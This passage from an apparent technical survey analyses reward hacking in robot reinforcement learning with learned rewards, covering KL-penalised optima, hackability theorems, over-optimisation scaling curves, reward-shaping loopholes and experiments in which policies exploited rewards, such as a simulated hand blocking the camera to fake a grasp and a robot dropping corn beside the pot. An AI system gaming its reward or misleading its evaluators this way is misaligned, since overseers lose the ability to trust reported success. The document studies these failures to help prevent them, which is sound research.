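With an average error of 0.01 and C = 1, the regret is at most 0.02. With C = 50, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best-of-300 example, the share of the high-scoring failure rises from 1% to 95%, so C is about 95. If the test set contains no examples of a behaviour that training produces, no value of C is large enough. A low test error is therefore reassuring only while the policy produces roughly the same mix of episodes as the test set.

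### The optimum under a KL penalty

Unrestrained training optimises for the highest-scoring outcome alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a language model with the highest possible expected reward would produce only the top-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. For a robot with a misspecified reward, the top-scoring outcome may be a failure.

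Many training methods therefore charge the policy for departing from its initial behaviour. Write τ for an episode, r(τ) for its score, and π(τ) and π₀(τ) for the probabilities that the trained and initial policies produce it. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(τ)·r(τ) − β·KL(π, π₀)

where

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(τ)·ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

This second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies produce each episode with the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation.

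The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which follows in four steps:

1. Define a candidate policy π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(τ) = β·ln(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·ln Z.
3. Put this expression for r(τ) into J. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π\*).
4. The term β·ln Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

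Korbak and colleagues give this result for text, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of states, the form that suits a robot's episodes.

The optimal policy produces the same episodes as the initial policy, but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one episode scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 1.65 at β = 0.2 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

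The formula assumes that training finds the optimum and that the policy can produce any mixture of episodes. A robot chooses its movements but not how a peg bounces, so it can't always reach the exact mixture. Under the formula, training also never produces an episode that the initial policy could not, whereas real training can lead to new behaviour. For that reason, *CriticHack* treats the formula as a first-order description when training changes a whole robot policy.

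### Which outcomes grow

Suppose the initial policy inserts the peg in 20% of episodes and leaves it beside the hole in 15%. The remaining 65% are other failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, every episode with the same outcome gets the same score. At β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True insertion | 20% | 0.65 | 25.79 | 5.16 | 52% |
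| Peg beside the hole | 15% | 0.60 | 20.09 | 3.01 | 30% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 2.72 | 1.77 | 18% |

Both the success rate and the share of episodes that end with the peg beside the hole more than double. The gaming occurs even though the reward ranks the outcomes sensibly, with true insertions highest. Most of the initial episodes are other failures with low scores, and as these become rarer, both high-scoring outcomes become more common.

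The general rule comes from the same formula. Write λ = 1/β for the strength of optimisation. For an outcome with score r,

ln(new share) = ln(initial share) + λ·r − ln Z

As λ increases, the left side changes at the rate

r − (current average score over all episodes)

so an outcome grows as long as it scores above the current average. Under weak optimisation, this is still the initial policy's average, which is 0.35 in the example. True insertions and pegs beside the hole both score more than that, so both grow.

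If scores vary within an outcome, the outcome's mean score replaces r under weak optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition to explain why language models trained on human feedback can become more likely to agree with a user's false belief. *CriticHack* applies it to robot policies.

Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for the change in an outcome's share at any strength of optimisation:

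change = p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the initial share, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over episodes with the outcome, and m₀ is the same average over all other episodes. For the peg beside the hole, the change in share is 0.15 × 0.85 × (20.09 − 8.15)/9.94, or about 0.15, which matches the rise from 15% to 30%. Because of the factor p·(1 − p), an outcome's share changes little if the initial policy almost never or almost always produces it, unless the difference in scores is large.

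Shapira and colleagues apply the formula separately to each prompt. A robot's starting state plays the same role as a prompt, because the robot can't swap a difficult start for an easy one. The relevant average is therefore over episodes that begin in the same state.

### Two regimes

As optimisation strengthens, the average score rises, so an outcome that began above the average can end up below it. The next table continues the example and adds a case where the reward gives the peg beside the hole 0.70, slightly more than it gives a true insertion.

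| β | Insertions (beside the hole scores 0.60) | Beside the hole (0.60) | Insertions (beside the hole scores 0.70) | Beside the hole (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 26% | 19% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 30% | 43% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 31% | 44% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

While low-scoring failures are still common, the two versions of the reward have similar effects: insertions and pegs beside the hole increase together.

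Once the low-scoring failures have almost disappeared, one of the two remaining outcomes can become more common only if the other becomes rarer, so the results for the two scores diverge. When the peg beside the hole scores 0.60, that outcome peaks at just under 32% of episodes and then declines, so stronger optimisation eventually removes the gaming. When it scores 0.70, true success peaks at about 45%, near β = 0.14. Over-optimisation then sets in, and true success falls while the average learned reward keeps rising.

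Below β = 0.03, the policy trained on the 0.70 version inserts the peg less often than the initial policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the initial one, as it does here. By that definition, the policy at β = 0.05 is not hacking the reward, although it leaves the peg in the wrong place in two thirds of its episodes. Success rates described as free of reward hacking can therefore come from policies that still game the reward often.

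When optimisation is strong, an outcome's mean score no longer reliably predicts whether it will become more common. Suppose that 15 of the earlier 100 attempts leave the peg beside the hole, and that one of these scores 0.95 while the other 14 score 0.20. Their mean score is 0.25, below the overall average of 0.30, so weak optimisation makes this outcome rarer. Its share falls from 15% to 14% at β = 1, but as optimisation gets stronger it rises to 18% at β = 0.2 and 95% at β = 0.05. Nearly all of that 95% consists of copies of the attempt that scored 0.95. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few extremely high scores can outweigh a low mean in this way.

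### When a reward is hackable

These examples depend on particular numbers. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether any imperfect reward can rule out such conflicts. They call an imperfect reward, or proxy, hackable if some policy A has a higher expected proxy reward than another policy B but a lower expected true reward.

The peg reward that gives 0.65 for insertion, 0.60 for leaving the peg beside the hole and 0.20 for other failures is hackable, even though it ranks true insertions first. A policy that always leaves the peg beside the hole never succeeds, yet its average learned reward is 0.60. A policy that inserts the peg half the time and fails in other ways the rest of the time averages only 0.425. If insertion is all that matters, a useful reward can avoid every such conflict between reward and success only by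 giving both kinds of failure the same score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this strictness is general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and all small variations of it. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. The theorem still applies when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, because that set also contains a policy and all small variations of it.

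If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, any true reward has a useful proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because it never favours a set of rooms with a lower true value. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, it becomes hackable, since cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which have a higher true value together.

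These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A reward that scores a window of video fits this description only if the state includes the window.

The definition is also very strict: it counts a conflict even when training would never find the better policy, or when the loss in true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict, because it requires true reward to actually fall below that of the initial policy. The theorem is best read as a reason not to expect a learned reward to be safe under unlimited optimisation, and not as a prediction of how much damage a given training run will do.

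### More capable policies

Whether a policy exploits a hackable reward depends partly on what the policy can do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately misspecified rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the policy network and, in some settings, the training time, the precision of the policy's actions or the quality of its observations.

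For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more of the training reward and less of the true reward. In four of these cases, the drop in true reward came with a sudden change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example is a highway where some cars have to merge from a side road. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward increased with average speed. Policies with small networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars they controlled before they could merge. The many cars already on the highway kept moving fast, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

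Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic policy control acceleration more precisely, its training reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, with a training reward that underweighted smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward at first, then lowered it.

The training reward and the true reward were usually positively correlated across episodes, even in settings where the policy gamed the reward. A positive correlation therefore does not rule out gaming, but the pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed none.

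A robot policy could follow the same pattern. A clumsy policy may be unable to set a peg down neatly beside the hole. Better control would make this possible, though it would also make insertion easier. Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards and no robot arms, so their experiments support the general mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is with learned robot rewards.

### Measured curves of over-optimisation

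Gao and colleagues measured the decline in true performance systematically in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large model's score as the true reward.

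Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies. The true gain followed two curves, depending on the method:

- best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, as true success did in the example where the peg beside the hole scored 0.70. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 attempts per choice.

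Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores and weaker over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given distance from the initial policy, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, it fits the derivation above, in which β controls how strongly the policy responds to the scores but does not change the scores.

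They found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues. But they compared only two sizes, both far larger than typical robot policies, whereas Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and often saw the change at a particular threshold. Greater capability can make gaming worse, but these experiments don't show that it always does.

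Later tests support the general shape of the curves more than any exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

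Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

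where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly ln M, and more data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

The predicted dependence on M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best true scores. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training policies, so their study did not test reinforcement learning. None of these three studies involved a robot, and engineers can't use their constants to decide when to stop training one.

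### How an imperfect reward can still help

Every curve from Gao and colleagues rises before it falls, and some kinds of error would never produce a fall at all. Suppose the score is the true quality of an episode plus random noise, with both following independent normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality for a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score)·V/(V + N)

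where V is the variance of the true quality and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, an episode that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Selecting for higher scores wastes half the effort, but it never makes the true result worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline they measured to systematic errors on outputs unlike the reward model's training data. They give the example of a model that learns to link long answers with quality and then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

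Random errors are more harmful in robot training than this calculation suggests. A fixed neural network gives the same images the same score every time, so an error that looks random across a test set is repeatable. If the policy can reproduce images that the network scores too highly, training can make it do so regularly.

Misspecified rewards do not always reduce true performance. Pan and colleagues tested nine, and for four of them true performance did not fall as networks grew. One of the four rewarded a Riverraid player for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned more points. However, some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, and so collected the survival reward without playing.

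When training makes some failures more common along with successes, whether the policy has improved depends on how much harm those failures do. In the example where the peg beside the hole scores 0.60, training at β = 0.2 raises insertions from 20% to 52% and pegs beside the hole from 15% to 30%. This is a large improvement if a misplaced peg is no worse than any other failure. But on an assembly line where a high score is taken as proof of success, the misplaced peg may go unnoticed and spoil the finished product. If each insertion is worth 1, each ordinary failure 0 and each unnoticed misplaced peg −c, training helps only if c is less than about 2.1.

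## How the way progress is paid creates loopholes

A progress measure gives every state s in an episode a score p(s), and the designers must decide how to turn these scores into rewards. A bad choice can reward the wrong behaviour even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

Suppose the peg is hovering over the hole, the progress score is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The table gives the total discounted reward for three things the robot could do next. For simplicity, every move takes one step, and the robot is rewarded only for progress.

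| Payment at each step | Insert the peg (score 1), which ends the episode | Push it most of the way in (score 0.9) and hold it there | Push it halfway in (score 0.8), pull it out and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new score | 1.0 | 90 | 65 |
| The rise in score, if any | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 |
| The change in score, up or down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

### Paying the score at every step

Holding the peg at 0.9 pays

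0.9 + 0.99·0.9 + 0.99²·0.9 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90

Inserting the peg earns a reward of 1 and stops all further rewards, so finishing is worthwhile only if it also earns a bonus of more than 89. A time limit of 200 steps barely helps, because 200 rewards of 0.9 are still worth 78 after discounting.

The completion bonus must be even larger if the last push is risky. Suppose the push works half the time, and otherwise the peg slips out and stays at a score of 0.3, which is worth 30. Completion must then be worth 150 for the push to be as good, on average, as holding still.

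Engineers can instead let the episode continue after success, so that an inserted peg earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. This removes the need for a bonus, but the risky push is still worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would earn more by holding the peg still.

### Paying for changes in the score

Rewarding only increases in progress gives the robot nothing for holding still, but it lets the robot earn more by undoing and repeating its work. Each time the robot pulls the peg out and pushes it back in, it earns another 0.3. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such loops earn reward when an agent is rewarded for entering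 an area but not penalised for leaving it.

Also penalising falls in the progress score removes nearly all of this gain. The remaining 0.15 arises because the fall comes one step after the rise, so discounting makes the penalty slightly smaller than the reward.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that discounting has a broader effect. Over an endless episode, paying for every change adds up to

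−p(s₀) + (1 − γ)·(p(s₁) + γp(s₂) + γ²p(s₃) + …)

The sum in brackets is the total reward when the robot receives the score at every step. Rewarding changes in the score therefore gives the robot the same objective, scaled down by a factor of 100 when γ is 0.99. Tan and colleagues call this a semantic trap, in which the robot chooses a safe state with a high score over a risky attempt to complete the task.

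Whether the robot does better by holding still depends on how risky the last step is. At a score of 0.9, holding still gains nothing, while an insertion guaranteed to succeed adds 0.1. But if a failed push drops the score to 0.3, the robot risks losing 0.6 to gain 0.1, and the push must succeed more than 86% of the time to be worth trying. Precise insertion tasks often have a risky last step like this.

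Zhang and colleagues point out that some models predict the change in progress between two images instead of scoring each state. If designers use these predictions directly as rewards, the rewards may not add up to zero when the robot returns to where it started. If a model predicts +0.30 for pushing the peg in and −0.25 for pulling it out, the robot gains 0.05 each time it does both.

Robo-Dopamine also predicts changes, but it first adds them up into a running score. Because errors can build up in this sum, it averages the running score with two other estimates, one made by comparison with the start image and the other with the goal image. On three real-robot tasks, the success rate was 85.0% with the average and 70.0% with the running score alone.

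### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add progress payments without changing which policy is best. They kept the task reward, for example 1 for a completed insertion, and added

γp(s′) − p(s)

at every step, where s is the old state and s′ the new one. The score p is called the potential. Over three steps, the discounted payments are

(γp₁ − p₀) + γ(γp₂ − p₁) + γ²(γp₃ − p₂) = γ³p₃ − p₀

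Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After N steps, the total is γᴺp_N − p₀. In an endless episode, γᴺ shrinks to zero and leaves only −p₀, which the robot cannot influence because it is fixed before the first action.

A loop now gives exactly the same total reward as waiting. Pushing the peg from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.292, and pulling it back gives −0.305. After discounting, the two steps add up to −0.00995, the same as hovering at 0.5 for two steps. The first step still gives a large reward, so a policy can be drawn into the loop early in training, even though looping is no better than waiting.

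The same cancellation works from any state s. It lowers the long-term value of every action by p(s), so their order stays the same. In the risky push example, with a task reward of 1 for insertion, holding the peg at 0.9 forever is worth −0.9. Trying the push is worth −0.9 plus its probability of success, so any chance of success now makes it worthwhile.

Tan and colleagues use this rule for Robo-Dopamine. Without it, success on the three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots tended to stop in states that were merely good enough.

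### The final state and other conditions

Because real episodes end, the term γᴺp_N remains in the total. Grześ gives an example in which this term makes the worse action score higher. One action leads to a final state with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other leads to a final state with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the first action's total reward is 1,000γ and the second's is 100 + 10γ, so the first scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

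The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. The last step then subtracts the progress reward the robot has accumulated. Leaving out the last shaping reward does not work, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials. If a time limit stops the episode, the state it stops in also counts as final, though that state can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes.

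The cancellation also requires that the score subtracted when the robot leaves a state equal the score added when it entered. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states, which covers progress models that receive several past frames. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas current systems often revise theirs during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the guarantee has been extended to potentials that change over time.

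A drawback of the guarantee is that a violent failure can score the same as a gentle one. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the task rewards only reaching the goal and the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal gets the same total reward.

This applies to the table strike even if the progress measure recognises it perfectly. Suppose the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at the impact. The robot loses about 0.4, but earns it back as it recovers. If it then inserts the peg, its total is the same as for a clean insertion of equal length. Designers who want the strike to lower the total must include it in the task reward, as Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues did with their collision penalty.

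### Event2Reward and lost progress

Shaping does not change which policy is best, but a poor progress measure can still slow learning. If the score rises while the robot is dropping the peg, the robot gets immediate credit for the drop, and training needs many more attempts to correct this. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains the score to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved.

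Ordinary successful episodes get the usual labels based on time. For episodes in which something goes wrong, annotators mark events and the states before and after them. They do not have to decide how much progress each frame represents. Each event limits what the score may do:

| Event | Required score |
|---|---|
| Stall | Stays close to its earlier level |
| Loss, then recovery | Lower during the loss than before it or after recovery |
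| Loss without recovery | Lower than before the loss |
| No further progress | No higher than at the last real advance |

For a loss with recovery, the penalty on a score p during the loss is

max(0, p − (the lower of the scores before and after) + m)²

where m is a safety margin. Suppose the scores are 0.60 before the robot drops the peg and 0.55 after it picks the peg up again, and m is 0.10. A score of 0.58 during the loss gets a penalty of (0.58 − 0.55 + 0.10)², or about 0.017. At 0.45 or below, there is no penalty.

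The full dataset contains 72,592 real-robot episodes, of which 46,958 are failures. Nie and colleagues used 61,691 episodes for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the episodes separately. On the 8,146 episodes from RoboArena, they agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time, and a third person reviewed the disputed cases.

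These labels could help when the peg ends up beside the hole. If annotators notice that the peg never went in, the rule for no further progress trains the model not to score the final frames above the last real advance. The labels are less useful for a table strike, because Nie and colleagues count a loss only when the robot undoes something it had achieved. A strike that leaves the peg in the gripper may not lower the score.

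During policy training, Event2Reward adds the shaping term to a separate task reward and sets the potential to zero in final states. The table shows average success rates, with the same amount of training for every entry in a column. The LIBERO tasks are simulated, and training on the real robots lasted 30 minutes per task.

| Reward | 40 LIBERO tasks | Three real insertion tasks | Three other real tasks |
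|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 44.4% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| *Robometer* | 48.0% | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 62.5% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

A learned reward did not always help. On one group of ten LIBERO tasks, policies trained with Robometer reached 56.4%, compared with 66.4% for policies trained with the task reward alone.

A controlled comparison on four LIBERO tasks supports the idea behind Event2Reward more directly. Success averaged over training was 36.7% with time and event labels, 19.6% with time labels alone, and 19.4% with time labels and comparisons between whole episodes. Event labels alone were not enough, because they specify only the direction of change. A model trained further on event labels alone produced scores that varied by only 0.002 within an episode, too little to guide a policy.

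With both kinds of label, the model met only 54% of the requirements on test episodes with an unrecovered loss, up from 42% with time labels alone, so its score still often doesn't fall when it should. None of these tests measured collisions.

### Errors in the final score

Some designs use progress changes as the only reward. Without discounting, and without setting the final potential to zero, the payments add up to

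final progress − initial progress

If the model wrongly scores a peg beside the hole at 0.95 and the episode started at 0, the robot earns 0.95, almost as much as the 1.00 for a correctly scored insertion. If the model gives real insertions only 0.90, the misplaced peg earns more. Because the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, the robot gains nothing from loops, but any error in the final score becomes an equal error in its total reward.

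Setting the final potential to zero removes this error from the shaping rewards, but the incentive to finish must then come from a task reward. Robo-Dopamine bases its task reward on the same learned score, giving 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the misplaced peg still receives the full completion reward. Shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy under this task reward, and that policy may leave the peg in the wrong place.

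*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) claims the same guarantee for a reward that contains only the shaping term. With no task reward, the guarantee is empty. If the episode is endless or its final potential is zero, every policy earns −p₀, so none is better than another. If the episode ends with a nonzero potential, the robot has an incentive to reach a high final score, whether or not that score is correct.

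### When a learned detector ends the episode

A learned success detector often both gives the completion reward and ends the episode. Ending the episode also creates incentives, which depend on the reward the robot would receive by continuing.

If the robot earns its progress score at every step, it gains by stopping just short of the success detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, holding the peg at a score of 0.94 forever is worth 94.

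A penalty for every step has the opposite effect. With a penalty of 1 per step, an endless search totals −100, while a false success that ends the episode after 20 steps totals about −18. The robot therefore gains by fooling the detector even if success carries no bonus. It can also gain by ending the episode in other ways. If a collision ends the episode with a penalty of 50, a robot that cannot find the hole loses less by hitting the table immediately than by searching forever.

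A reward like Robo-Dopamine's can favour a false success that is faster and more reliable than the real one. Suppose that leaving the peg beside the hole takes 40 steps and always passes the detector, while a real insertion takes 60 steps and works 70% of the time. If episodes start at a score of zero and the final potential is zero, the false success is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, and the attempted insertion is worth 0.7 × 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.38. The progress model scores a real insertion slightly higher, but the threshold turns both scores into the same reward of 1.

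Stopping at the first positive result also means that a single false positive can end a failed episode. If a detector made independent errors on 0.1% of frames, it would wrongly stop 26% of failed episodes lasting 300 frames. A policy can raise that share by learning to produce the views that cause the errors. Stopping early also hides what happens next, such as the peg toppling over when the gripper lets go.

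Missed successes also distort training. If the peg is fully inserted but the gripper blocks the camera, the robot receives no completion reward until it does something else that triggers the detector. It could move the gripper aside, which would be harmless, or pull the peg partly out for a clearer view, which would undo part of the insertion.

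## Experiments in which policies exploited a learned reward

OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a well-known early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object. This misled the people judging it, because the robot only appeared to be grasping. The method is the same as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained rewards on human choices between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, and the learned reward scored the rest.

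A better network would not have prevented this, because if people prefer the fake grasp, the training labels rank it higher, and a model that fits those labels well will reward it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the human judges. The peg beside the hole could mislead a person in the same way. One animation shows that this kind of gaming can happen, but not how often.

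### Similarity scores in three games

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied errors made by the reward model. They used games, not robots: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game; Minigrid, where an agent follows a series of instructions on a grid; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The reward model converts the agent's recent behaviour and a written instruction into vectors, then scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them.

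This score can be high even when the instruction has not been followed. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close although the outcomes differ. The score may also not reflect missing steps or steps done in the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then repair a machine could earn a high score just for picking up the tool.

Huang and colleagues tested this by altering correct pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They reversed the recording, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or cut one of them out. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores.

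The researchers then trained agents with these rewards. The table shows results for Pixl2R, a reward model that scores the current frame. The exploration bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
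| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with the proposed remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Remedy and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Adding the unmodified learned reward made the agents worse than adding nothing in all three games. In Minigrid, it cut the score by half.

To compare false positives with missed successes, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward from the true subgoals and added errors to it. One version left out a percentage of the subgoal rewards, while the other kept them all and added a single reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false rewards reduced performance more than the missing ones did.

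However, the same percentage can produce different amounts of error. On a hypothetical map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each, the first version at 20% removes 2 points, while the second adds 200 false rewards worth 20 points in total. The experiment shows that widespread small false rewards can do serious damage, but not that one false positive is worse than one missed success.

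Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that treats the learned reward as an estimate of future reward. An existing result limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, provided the estimate is never too high. This limit still holds when the learned reward misses a success, because the estimate stays low. False positives can raise the limit, which means the policy could perform worse, though not that it will.

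### Slower learning and gaming

An agent could score poorly in these games because false rewards send it on detours, so that it takes longer to learn the task, or because it learns to produce the rewarded failures more often, which is gaming. Extra training may eventually overcome the detours, but it can make gaming more frequent.

The scores in the table don't distinguish between these explanations. Some direct evidence of gaming comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where Huang and colleagues observed agents concentrating on easy movements that earned reward instead of harder, precisely timed actions. Agents were also rewarded for falling off cliffs. A stronger test would count how often a specific rewarded failure occurs before and after training, then compare that change with the change when agents are trained on true success.

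The proposed remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), makes the learned reward harder to earn. For each instruction, it pays once, and the amount is

max(b − f, 0)

where b is 1 if the similarity score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold using examples of correctly followed instructions. The number f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold at 70% of all steps, it is probably a false alarm, and the payment drops from 1 to 0.3.

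In Minigrid, the threshold alone raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and also subtracting f raised it to 37.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, combining this remedy with the exploration bonus worked much better than using either alone. But in Crafter, even with the remedy, every agent with a learned reward did worse than the agent with no added reward. The threshold also can't filter out a failure that looks as convincing as a success, and subtracting f lowers the reward for such a failure only after it has become common.

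### RoboReward's false positives during online training

*Robometer* tests two learned rewards while a real robot arm practises. The robot starts with π₀, a general policy that turns random noise and camera images into movements. π₀ stays fixed, and a second policy learns to choose noise that leads to higher rewards. The task is to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table and put it on the table.

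The robot loses 1 point per step and receives the reward model's score, which is between 0 and 1. When the model detects success, the robot does not lose the point for that step and the episode ends. If the model never detects success, the episode runs for 240 steps. A false detection therefore spares the robot the penalty for the remaining steps, which is the incentive to end episodes early described in the previous section.

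The table covers 10,000 steps of practice, or about 40 minutes. The initial policy succeeded 20% of the time.

| Reward model | Correct success detections | False success detections | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Of RoboReward's 51 success detections, 45 (88%) were wrong. It often gave the top score when the robot handled an object other than the bowl. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, so a reward with many false positives can help. These two success rates are rough because each comes from 20 trials. The comparison was also run by the developers of one of the two models.

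In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model determined when the robot moved on to the lid. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Before training, π₀ tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score. After training with RoboReward, the robot frequently dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

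Corn beside the pot is much like a peg beside the hole. The penalty per step was 2 points for the corn and 1 point for the lid, so a false detection also reduced the penalty for each remaining step. This gave the policy a clear incentive to drop the corn in the wrong place. But the policy tended to do this from the start, and the unchanged success rate doesn't show whether training made the error more frequent or merely failed to correct it.

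### CriticHack's drawer experiment

*CriticHack*, a 2026 preprint, counts a specific failure and includes a control trained on the true outcome. In its main task, a simulated robot must open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

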